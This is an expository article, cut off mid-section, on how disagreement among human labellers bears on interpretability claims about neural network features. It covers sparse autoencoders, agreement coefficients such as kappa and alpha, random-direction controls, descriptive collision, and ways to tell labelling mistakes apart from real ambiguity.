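# What disagreement between human labellers says about interpretability claims

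## What are people asked to judge about a model feature?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers in this field often claim that some part of a network represents a concept, such as a bridge, sarcasm or an error in computer code. To check such a claim, they often show people, called labellers, the inputs to which that part responds and ask them to describe, rate or tag what they see. Labellers often disagree, which can happen because they are careless, because that part of the network has no single meaning, or because the researchers' question was imprecise. The cause matters because researchers use the labels to decide whether the claim holds.

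### Features, activations and explanations

A *feature*, in the broad sense used here, is any internal unit of a model under study: a single neuron, a direction in the space of a layer's values, or a unit that a second network has learned. Its *activation* measures how strongly it responds to an input. Some researchers use the word more strictly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "feature" for structures whose activation both predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour with respect to it. Labellers usually see a unit before anyone has shown that it meets both conditions.

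Single neurons turned out to be poor candidates for concepts because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they activate on several unrelated concepts. A *monosemantic* feature activates on only one. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the idea that a layer encodes far more concepts than it has dimensions, in directions that are nearly at right angles, so that each neuron helps encode many concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

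A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few units from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, their approximation is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

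where $x$ is the list of values in one layer of the model, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation, which is never negative. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the activations, and the second penalty pushes most activations to zero. The largest of these SAEs had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word).

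SAE training does not refer to human concepts. It produces each feature as a numbered direction, and somebody then has to look at the inputs that activate the feature and propose an *explanation*, a short description of what makes it activate. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated explanation fails, reports that a typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features. That is too many for people to inspect by hand, so language models now write most explanations. A feature also may not have a tidy explanation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that SAE training does not restrict how similar two features may be, so two features can each look clear alone yet have no discernible difference between them.

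### Four tasks for labellers

The most open-ended task is writing an explanation of the feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described a feature in their own words and scored its interpretability and semantic complexity from 0 to 100. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), an algorithm sorted one feature's activating inputs into clusters, a person named each cluster, and the same person then rated how polysemantic the feature seemed on an 11-point scale. For one feature, the person wrote "time measurements" and a model labeller (a language model doing the same job) wrote "units of time". For another, the person's names included "encryption" and the model's included "personal experiences". Before counting disagreements between free descriptions, someone has to decide whether the labels differ in substance, as in the second example, or only in wording, as in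 the first.

When a model writes the explanation, the explanation is usually scored automatically too. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model reads documents from across the feature's activation range and writes a description of 10 to 20 tokens. Using only that description, the model then predicts where the feature will be active in a new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A low score may mean that the explanation is bad, or that the feature is too muddled for even a fair explanation to score well.

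Some studies ask labellers to rate a feature, which is quicker than describing it. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) asked whether each feature was "mostly monosemantic". Labellers answered yes, maybe or no, and added a short explanation where one applied. The study collected 405 ratings, five for each SAE. A few months earlier, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) had offered the same three answers but asked whether the feature was interpretable. These questions are easy to confuse, but a careful labeller could answer them differently. For example, a feature that activates only on cat breeds and tax forms has a good explanation, so the labeller could call it interpretable but not monosemantic.

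For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of its authors judged 30 randomly chosen features per SAE, using the 20 inputs that activated each feature most. They expected that they had passed some features that were really polysemantic and failed others whose pattern was too abstract to spot. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers also did the rating, independently scoring how plausible an interpretation was and counting a score of 4 or more as a pass. *ScopeSAE* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate 100 features per method with a written rubric, and checked its ratings against those of people.

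In a marking task, the researchers supply a concept and people mark the inputs that contain it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed crowdworkers an explanation and 15 images at a time and asked them to select the images in which the concept was present. The item (the thing that receives one label) is therefore an input paired with a concept, whereas in a rating task it is a whole feature. The researchers then compare the marks with the feature's activations.

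The choice of inputs affects which errors labellers can detect. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that activates on pets, and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the first three. If labellers see only those three and judge whether an explanation fits them, "pet" and "animal" both get full marks, while "dog" gets two out of three. "Animal" scores worse than "pet" only if labellers also judge the images that don't activate the neuron. Studies that show people only the strongest activations therefore cannot catch an explanation that is too broad, however well their labellers agree.

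Odd-one-out tasks don't use explanations. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave labellers five short texts, four that activate a feature and one intruder that does not, and asked them to pick the intruder. The four came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the intruder activated some other feature. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and people did far better than that on most features. Earlier researchers used a forced-choice version on image networks, in which people saw two images and chose the one that strongly activates the feature.

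The activations determine the right answer to these tasks before anyone labels anything, so researchers can count wrong answers. A wrong answer may come from a feature with no visible pattern as easily as from an inattentive labeller. A right answer, however, does not show what the labeller had in mind. Two people can pick the same intruder for different reasons, so they may disagree about what the feature means even when their answers match.

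### Where disagreement can come from

Artstein and Poesio argue in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, that if labellers are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. Labellers judging a model feature may also disagree because the feature itself combines unrelated meanings.

A mistake is a label that the labeller would withdraw on a second look or with better knowledge. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated their labellers' error rate at roughly 13% by comparing their answers with existing image labels. They chose neurons with plain concepts such as "lizard" for this test, so the figure is a reasonable estimate of mistakes but a poor guide to how often people would differ over a vaguer concept.

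A feature can itself have several meanings. If it activates on passages about encryption and on passages about childhood, one labeller may notice the encryption passages and another the childhood passages, and both describe something the feature does respond to.

A labelling task is underspecified when its instructions allow more than one reasonable reading. Barez and colleagues give the example of "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A labeller asked to mark passages that fit "bank", with no further guidance, must decide whether to mark every use of the word or only one of its senses. Labellers who decide differently can each be right under their own reading, so hiring more of them will not resolve the disagreement.

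All of these can occur in one dataset, but they need different fixes. Mistakes call for more labels or better labellers, a feature with several meanings calls for a different claim about it, and an underspecified task calls for new instructions.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. It makes the labellers look more reliable than they are when one label is much more common than the other. In an example that Artstein and Poesio repeat, 95% of items belong to one category, and two labellers who assign labels at random in that proportion still agree on 90.5% of them. This is a constant problem in marking tasks, because most concepts are absent from most inputs.

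An agreement coefficient removes the part that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, for two labellers, is

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_1(k)\,p_2(k)$$

where $A_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_1(k)$ and $p_2(k)$ are the shares of items to which each labeller gives label $k$. $A_e$ is the agreement to expect if both kept their own habits, one marking often and the other seldom, but ignored what was in the items. Kappa is thus the portion of the possible agreement beyond chance that the labellers achieved. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level, and it can fall below 0.

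Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement: $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement that chance would produce. For yes/no labels, the definitions in *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive text from documents, simplify to

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{N-1}{Y Z}\sum_u \frac{y_u\, z_u}{m_u - 1}$$

Item $u$ has $m_u$ labels, of which $y_u$ are "yes" and $z_u$ are "no". $Y$ and $Z$ are the total numbers of "yes" and "no" labels over all items with at least two labels, and $N = Y + Z$. Alpha works with any number of labellers and with missing labels. It estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled, whereas kappa uses how often each labeller gives each answer. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) adds weights for ordered answers, so that "yes" against "maybe" can count as a smaller gap than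 "yes" against "no". In one of its worked examples, two people agree on six of ten items, but the correction for chance lowers their score to an alpha of 0.095.

The threshold for a good kappa is a convention. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compares several scales, including Landis and Koch's, which calls a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". Computational linguists have tended to trust data when agreement reaches 0.8 and to tolerate values between 0.67 and 0.8, a practice that *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) challenges.

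### The "court" example

An invented case shows why the convention can mislead. A feature activates on 12 of 24 passages. All 12 contain the word "court", 8 in passages about law and 4 in passages about tennis, and the other 12 passages do not contain the word. Four labellers mark the passages that fit "court". Two read this narrowly, as the legal institution, and mark 8. Two read it widely, as the word, and mark 12. Set against each other, one narrow and one wide labeller produce these counts:

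| | Wide labeller marks it | Wide labeller does not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow labeller marks it | 8 | 0 |
| Narrow labeller does not | 4 | 12 |

The narrow labeller and the wide one agree on 20 of 24 passages, so $A_o = 0.83$. The narrow labeller marks a third of the passages and the wide one marks half, which gives $A_e = \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.33/0.5 = 0.67$. Alpha is 0.66 for this pair and 0.77 for all four labellers, because the two narrow labellers agree perfectly with each other, as do the two wide ones. By the usual conventions, these values indicate substantial agreement with a little noise.

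This disagreement is entirely systematic, since it falls only on the tennis passages and the labellers would repeat it on the next hundred passages. If the wide labeller were replaced by a careless one who also means "law" but wrongly marks four passages about cooking, the table would keep the same four numbers. Kappa would stay at 0.67 because the formula uses only the counts, regardless of which passages produced them. Artstein notes more generally that an overall coefficient can hide differences between labellers and differences in the difficulty of items.

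Reidsma and Carletta tested how different kinds of labelling error affect a classifier. They simulated data with known true labels, corrupted the labels either with random errors or by overusing one label, and trained a classifier on the result. Random errors did little harm because they contained no pattern to learn. When the errors were systematic, the classifier learned them and then scored well against test labels with the same bias. In the worst cases, this happened even at a kappa above 0.8. They studied dialogue labelling, but researchers who score explanations against human annotations face the same risk whenever those annotations share a bias.

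In the "court" example, the labellers' slant changes the conclusion about the feature. The wide labellers marked all 12 activating passages as containing the concept, which makes "court" a perfect explanation. The narrow labellers marked only 8, which makes the explanation look too narrow, as "dog" does for a neuron that activates on pets. Neither group made a mistake, because the instruction didn't specify whether "court" meant the word or a meaning. Clearer instructions would make the four labellers agree, but wouldn't show whether the feature is polysemantic. The labels would be the same whether it responds separately to courtrooms and to tennis courts or only to the five letters.

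## How often do labellers agree about features, and what does their agreement show?

Many interpretability studies collect human labels without reporting how often the labellers agreed. In the studies that do report it, agreement coefficients range from 0.32 to 0.83. Part of this spread comes from differences in the questions asked. In *From Input to Output*, the same two researchers reached 0.83 on one question and 0.58 on another about the same 40 features. High agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because labellers find patterns in random directions of a model's activation space as often as in its neurons.

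### Studies that measured agreement

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues studied groups of words that BERT, an early Google language model, represents similarly. They ran news text through the model and sorted the last-layer vectors for about 210,000 words into 1,000 clusters. Three labellers then examined 279 randomly chosen clusters, with the sentences the words came from, and answered yes, no or don't know when asked whether each was meaningful. A cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared a linguistic property, such as naming ice-hockey teams or beginning with "anti".

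Dalvi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two labellers. It uses the average share of labeller pairs who agree on an item, and it estimates chance agreement from all the labellers' pooled answers. Kappa was 0.61 for whether a cluster was meaningful and 0.64 for whether two neighbouring clusters would form a meaningful group. After settling their disagreements, the labellers counted 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) as meaningful.

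These figures allow a rough estimate of how many clusters divided the labellers. If 87% of the original answers were also "yes", two labellers would agree by chance on about 77.5% of clusters, and a kappa of 0.61 would correspond to actual agreement of about 91%. When one of three labellers dissents, two of the three pairs disagree, so a 9% disagreement rate between pairs would mean that about 13% of the clusters, or 37, divided the labellers. That is close to the 36 clusters that were finally labelled not meaningful. The labellers agreed on most clusters, but the way they settled the others could have moved the 87% by several points.

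Both kappas measure agreement on yes/no questions. The labellers also named the concept in each meaningful cluster, producing 174 different names, but they chose from a growing list of names approved in earlier rounds. Because the list itself makes names consistent, consistent names are poor evidence that three people would have arrived at the same concept independently.

*From Input to Output* shows how much agreement depends on the question labellers are asked. Its system describes what activates an SAE feature, what the model's output shifts towards when researchers amplify the feature, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might activate on words about cats and make "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Two researchers agreed on whether the proposed connection was plausible for 37 of 40 features (kappa 0.826). They agreed on only 28 (kappa 0.576) when they classified each connection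 as "Equivalent" (the same concept on both sides), "Shift" (different concepts with a recognisable link) or "Break" (no coherent link).

The published agreement of 0.70 and kappa of 0.576 imply chance agreement of about 0.29. Two people who use three labels at the same rates agree by chance at least a third of the time, so the two researchers must have used the labels at different rates. If the figures are exact, at least 11 of the 12 disagreements must be of the same kind, with one researcher choosing a particular label and the other choosing a particular different one. This looks more like two people drawing the line between two categories in different places than like carelessness, which would have scattered the disagreements. But the sample is small, and a single extra disagreement would lower the plausibility kappa by about 0.06.

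Agreement was much lower in a study of why models make errors. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (Ali, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) examines models that estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. The paper's system finds regions where the estimate is badly wrong and names a likely cause. These labels describe errors rather than features, but in both cases people check a short, believable description of a model's internals or behaviour.

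Five labellers each judged 300 regions without seeing the system's answers. They chose a main cause from five options (the edge of an object in front of another, a thin object, a surface without texture, a reflection, or poor lighting) or answered "other / cannot tell". All had read a guideline and practised on 20 examples with feedback. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.32.

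Ali and colleagues registered three conditions for success before collecting any ratings, and their study met none of them. Alpha had to reach 0.4, and it fell short. On the regions it labelled, the system had to match the labellers' consensus more often than someone who always gave the most common answer, but it matched 25% of the time and that person would have matched 33%. At least three of the system's five labels had to be right more often than their overall frequency would predict, but only the label for untextured surfaces met that standard.

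The labellers most often disagreed over whether an error came from a thin object or from an edge. Ali and colleagues suggest this is because most error regions are thin bands along edges, whatever caused them. If so, the images did not contain enough information to tell the two causes apart. Rushing may also have contributed, since the two labellers from outside the project typically spent about four seconds on each region. But both were in the most consistent group of three, whose alpha was 0.48.

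| Study | Question | Labellers and items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Is this cluster of words meaningful? | 3 labellers, 279 clusters | Fleiss' kappa 0.61 |
| *From Input to Output* | Is this connection plausible? | 2 labellers, 40 features | Cohen's kappa 0.826 |
| *From Input to Output* | Which of three types is it? | 2 labellers, 40 features | Cohen's kappa 0.576 |
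| Ali and colleagues | What caused this error? | 5 labellers, 300 regions | Krippendorff's alpha 0.32 |

The two highest agreement values come from yes/no questions, and the two lowest come from questions about type or cause. Four results from three studies are too few to establish a rule, and the studies differ in many other ways. But agreement that a feature is interpretable does not show that labellers would agree on what it means.

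### Designs that cannot reveal disagreement

Labellers can disagree about a feature only if at least two of them see it. In several well-known studies, either no two labellers saw the same feature or the published results do not show whether they would have agreed.

The 2024 study of gated SAEs collected only one rating per feature, so it can't show how often labellers agree about the same feature. For the language model Pythia-2.8B, five labellers each rated one feature from each of 30 SAEs, for a total of 150 features. For Gemma-7B, seven labellers rated 192 features in the same way. This design suited the study's purpose, which was to compare two kinds of SAE. Each labeller rated both kinds, so a strict labeller was strict towards both, and rating each feature once let the researchers cover as many features as possible.

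The researchers tested whether some labellers gave higher ratings than others overall. They found weak signs of this (p = 0.03 for Gemma-7B and 0.13 for Pythia-2.8B) and concluded that the ratings had a significant subjective component. This kind of test can detect that one labeller is stricter than another, but not that two labellers answer "yes" equally often to different features.

The later study of JumpReLU SAEs followed a similar plan. Five labellers each rated whether one feature from each of 81 SAEs was "mostly monosemantic". The researchers reported similar shares of yes, maybe and no for each kind of SAE, but gave no measure of agreement. In the study of sparse feature circuits, crowdworkers rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. That result compares average ratings, which can be the same whether or not people agree about individual features.

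Some studies have only one labeller. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with the units already present in a language model's feed-forward layers, which transform each word's vector separately. One person checked both sets manually and found conceptual features almost as easily among the model's own units as among the SAE features. The result therefore depends on where that person drew the line between a concept and a mere pattern of words.

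Other studies have several labellers but compare each of them only with a machine. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a new way of training SAEs, used the language model GPT-5-mini to score explanations and checked whether people would give similar scores. Three people each studied 30 features, wrote an explanation of each, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. Their predictions, 450 each, matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time.

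Jin and colleagues do not report how often the three people agreed with each other, but the rates at which each person matched GPT-5-mini set a minimum. Two people who differ from GPT-5-mini on 3.3% and 2.4% of predictions can differ from each other on at most 5.7%, so every pair agreed on at least 94% if all three judged the same texts. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if few of the texts activated the features. The scores that the people and GPT-5-mini gave to whole features matched less closely, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.86. People can also agree on predictions but not on explanations. One person might write "round objects" and another "the words round and circular", and their predictions might still match on all 15 texts.

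A crossed design, in which every labeller judges every feature, would measure disagreement directly. But it covers fewer features for the same amount of labelling, which is a disadvantage when an SAE has tens of thousands of them.

### Agreement about random directions

Even when labellers see the same feature and agree about it, they may be agreeing only about the inputs they were shown. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this with two controls in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They represented each sentence in a collection of texts by a single vector from BERT's final layer. For each neuron they chose, they found the ten sentences that activated it most. For one control, they picked random directions in the same space and found the ten sentences furthest along each. For the other, they drew ten sentences at random.

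Two labellers examined every set without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or random. They looked for a pattern, meaning a property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, which can be calculated from the published counts.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Split | Kappa |
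|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 0.70 |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | −0.10 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 0.14 |

The labellers found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, and the patterns were about equally strong, covering on average 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. No researcher would propose that BERT uses a randomly chosen direction to represent a concept. So if two people agree that the top sentences for a neuron share a pattern, their agreement is no reason to think the neuron is special.

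For the random directions, the labellers agreed on 82% of the sets, but kappa is slightly below zero. They never both answered "no", so their answers give no evidence that they could tell sets with a pattern from sets without one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. The labellers were right that the ten sentences were alike, but that similarity doesn't show that the direction represents what they have in common.

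Changing the texts exposes this mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of passages from Wikipedia, and sentences from novels. Among the Quora questions, one neuron responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets it responded to historical events with a date, and in the novels to people taking things out of pockets and bags. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Labellers who saw only one collection could have agreed perfectly on an explanation that failed on another.

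The choice of texts affected both the pattern and the labellers' agreement. Both labellers found a pattern in all 14 neuron sets from Wikipedia, but in only three of the six from novels.

Random directions produced patterns as readily as neurons did, so several patterns in one neuron may come from the texts and the arrangement of BERT's space rather than from polysemanticity. The neurons did have some general meaning. Some words became steadily more frequent as a neuron's activation rose in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia sets, and this overlap was about twice as large as it would be if the two collections were unrelated.

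The experiment concerns whole-sentence vectors in an old model and predates the use of SAEs on large language models, so its percentages do not apply to SAE features. The same kinds of controls can still be used for SAE features, and newer studies have applied similar ones to the automated scores that now replace most human labelling.

### Explanations of untrained networks

A network with random weights is an even stricter control, because it has learned nothing. Current language models are transformers, and Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers whose weights were still random. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports their finding that automated explanations scored about as well for these SAEs as for SAEs trained on real language models.

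Ye and colleagues included a random transformer in their comparison. They scored each explanation by how well a language model could use it to predict whether the feature would be active in new text, with 1 as a perfect score. On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, SAE features averaged 0.782 and the random transformer's features averaged 0.679. The trained model's advantage is real but modest, especially since the SAE scores varied by ±0.274. The two sets of features also differ in more than training. The random transformer's features were probably its own feed-forward units, because they reconstruct its activations perfectly, which a layer's own units do and an SAE does not.

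An untrained network can have features that people can explain, because text still passes through it and different words produce different activations. A unit can respond reliably to one word, or to a few words that happen to have similar vectors. An explanation such as "the word *despite*" would then be accurate and would predict new activations well, but it would describe the input and would not be evidence that the network had learned anything.

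In another automated test, the JumpReLU study included an SAE with random weights attached to a trained model, and scored explanations by how well they predicted the strength of each activation. The random SAE did markedly worse than the trained ones, though its explanations still had some predictive value. This does not contradict Heap and colleagues, because the JumpReLU study randomised the SAE and left the language model intact. It suggests that the result of such a control depends on what the researchers randomise and what the explanations are used to predict.

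These scores come from machines, but they bear on human agreement because researchers often defend a machine's scores by showing that people agree with them. Jin and colleagues cited their match rate of 97.3%, and *From Input to Output* reports that its system's pass/fail decisions matched one researcher's on 38 of the 40 features and the other's on 37. If people and machines apply the same test, and random networks do well on it, close agreement between people and machines does not solve the problem.

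### One explanation, many features

Labellers can also agree on an explanation that is true of a feature but doesn't distinguish it from other features. When many features receive the same explanation, McCann calls it "descriptive collision", the reverse of polysemanticity.

McCann reanalysed 722 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand for the study of sparse feature circuits. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features in 18 different places across the two models. Notes beside some of these labels recorded differences that the label left out, such as activating in algebra, scientific writing or several languages.

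To measure how much a label tells a reader about which feature it belongs to, McCann uses

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that have label $a$. The first term is the information needed to single out one feature, which is 9.50 bits for 722 features. The second is the information still missing, on average, after someone reads the label. If every feature had its own label, the second term would be zero. Here it is 2.85 bits, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features. The labels therefore supply 6.65 bits, or 70% of what identification requires.

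The 82% figure probably overstates how common the problem is in general. The researchers who wrote the labels were largely studying how models match verbs to singular and plural subjects, so they labelled many features that concern plurals. Features in successive layers may also pass along the same information and so deserve the same label. On the other hand, McCann counted only identical wording, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. The stated feature counts for the two models, 470 and 277 with one duplicate, do not add up to 722, but an error of that size could not remove the pattern.

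Agreement coefficients do not reflect this problem. Two labellers who both write "plural nouns" for all 101 features agree perfectly. Vaguer labels, such as "nouns", give people fewer opportunities to differ, so a researcher can raise agreement by making the labels less informative.

The usual automated test has the same weakness, because two features that are active on the same texts and have the same explanation must receive the same score. McCann proposes a test that compares a feature with others that are active on similar texts. A judge receives the explanation and two texts, one that activates only the feature in question and one that activates only the similar feature, and has to decide which text activates the feature in question. If "plural nouns" described both features equally well, the judge would do no better than chance. McCann does not run this test, and the prediction that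 different features share an explanation even more often when machines write the explanations than when humans do also remains untested.

Collision between features that fit the same label matters when a claim singles out one of them. "This feature responds to plural nouns" can be true of 101 features at once, but only one can be "the model's feature for plural nouns", and an account of the model's behaviour may depend on picking out the right one.

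### What agreement does establish

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it reflects what the researcher claims to be measuring. Agreement between independent labellers is evidence of reliability. If their agreement coefficient is high, similar people with the same inputs and instructions would probably give similar labels.

For features, agreement also indicates that the inputs share a property that people can recognise. The labellers in the BERT experiment disagreed on 38% of the random sets of sentences but on only 8% of the sets from neurons. Their agreement distinguished sets with shared patterns from arbitrary ones, but it could not distinguish neurons from random directions, because the sets from both had shared patterns.

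Low agreement supports a firmer conclusion than high agreement does. Suppose that every item has one correct label and that two labellers disagree on a share $d$ of the items. At least one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so

$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their error rates. The two researchers in *From Input to Output* disagreed on the type of connection for 30% of the features. If each connection has one correct type, their average accuracy was at most 85%. High agreement gives no matching guarantee, since two labellers who never disagree could both be wrong about every item. And if an item can have more than one correct label, the inequality no longer holds.

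The depth-estimation study shows that reliability can change a lot while validity barely changes. Ali and colleagues reported results for three groups drawn from their five labellers. Agreement among the labellers, measured by alpha, was 0.19 for the first three people, 0.32 for all five and 0.48 for the most consistent three. The system's agreement with each group's consensus stayed close to chance, with kappas of 0.063, 0.053 and 0.043 respectively.

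This makes it harder to blame the system's poor result on noisy labels, but it does not prove the labellers right. Ali and colleagues also compared the system's "edge" label with existing annotations of objects in the images. Given one region that the annotations marked as an edge and one that they did not, the system ranked the edge higher 85% of the time. This was partly because the annotations and the system used the same depth measurements, and the figure fell to 69% on images where people had marked the edges by hand. The same label matched the consensus of the five labellers for only 28% of regions, compared with the 21% expected from how often they chose it. The annotations record whether a region lies along an edge, while the labellers had to decide whether the edge caused the error. A region can lie along an edge and have failed for some other reason, so both sets of labels could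 be correct.

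## How can labelling mistakes be told apart from real ambiguity?

As the "court" example showed, one round of labels may not be enough to separate mistakes from ambiguity. To tell them apart, researchers also collect a second label from the same person, many more labels for the same item, or a written reason for each label. Much of this work concerns natural language inference (NLI), a task in which people read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Judging an explanation of a feature is a similar task, since people again decide whether a short statement fits some text.

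### What each hypothesis predicts

| Check | If the label is a mistake | If the item allows two readings |
|---|---|---|
| The same person labels the item again | The label often changes | The person keeps to one reading |
| Many more people label it | Few people repeat the odd label | The split persists |
| Labellers get more training or pay | Disagreement shrinks | Disagreement remains |
| Labellers review their own labels | They withdraw the label | They stand by it |
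| Other people review the reason | They reject it | They accept it, even if they chose another label |

Some cases fit neither pattern. A labeller who has misunderstood the instructions will repeat the same wrong label, and several who share the misunderstanding will form a lasting minority. The misunderstanding can be found only from the reasons they give for their labels. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) also describes items that nobody can label properly because the data do not contain enough information. Labellers who have to guess will change their answers from one occasion to the next, as careless labellers do, but the split between them will persist however many people answer.

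### Asking the same person twice

Repeat labelling measures *test-retest consistency*, how often people give the same label when they see an item again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, took four language datasets and chose 50 items from each that the original labellers had disagreed on. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled the items twice, two weeks apart, and matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time. On the natural language inference (NLI) items, they matched themselves 72.6% of the time and each other 58.6% of the time.

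The gap between those last two figures measures how far people hold different settled views. Suppose that person $i$ gives an item label $k$ with probability $p_i(k)$, independently each time. Then

$$A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{between}} = \tfrac12\,\Big\langle \sum_k \big(p_i(k)-p_j(k)\big)^2 \Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all pairs of different people. The gap is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, however erratic, and it grows as their tendencies move apart. On the NLI items, two people disagreed 41.4% of the time, while one person disagreed with their own earlier label 27.4% of the time. So about two thirds of the disagreement would have arisen without any lasting difference between people. The true share may be higher still, because anyone who remembered their first answer would look more consistent than they were.

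A person who sees both readings of an ambiguous item may choose one this week and the other two weeks later, so that result does not show that two thirds of the disagreement came from mistakes. Abercrombie and colleagues expected people to label ambiguous items inconsistently over time, and took stable disagreement as a sign of differing personal perspectives. To test this, two researchers sorted the items into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward ones. They often disagreed about the sorting (kappa was between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the dataset), and their categories did not predict how consistent the labels were (p = 0.26). The prediction that a person will label ambiguous items consistently is therefore the weakest in the table.

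Labellers sometimes disagree with each other but are consistent in their own judgments. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate on a five-point scale how alike two language model responses were. Different people's ratings of similarity in meaning correlated only moderately, at 0.445. But when the same person later saw the same pair in reverse order, their rating changed by at most a third of a point on average. If inattention had caused the disagreement, each person's own ratings would have been inconsistent too.

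A labeller's inconsistency can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the work months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently, using nearly the same sequence of labels shifted by one position. One expert is a very small sample, but the result shows that a changed label need not be a random slip.

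Researchers rarely collect this evidence. Abercrombie and colleagues found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported it. Harvey and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed how long to wait between the two rounds of labelling, which matters because consistency falls as the wait grows.

### Collecting many more labels

If each item has one true answer and labellers add random noise, their ratings should cluster around that answer. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this on 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. Fifty crowdworkers rated each pair on a slider from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and adjusting for how each person used the slider, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

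For every pair they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. Both have the form

$$p(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(r;\,\mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

where $r$ is a rating, and each of the $K$ clusters has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$. One model had a single cluster, and the other could use as many as the data supported. The researchers then compared how probable each model made the ten unseen ratings. A hard item with one true answer should produce a single wide cluster, while an item with two readings should produce two clusters that reappear in the unseen ratings.

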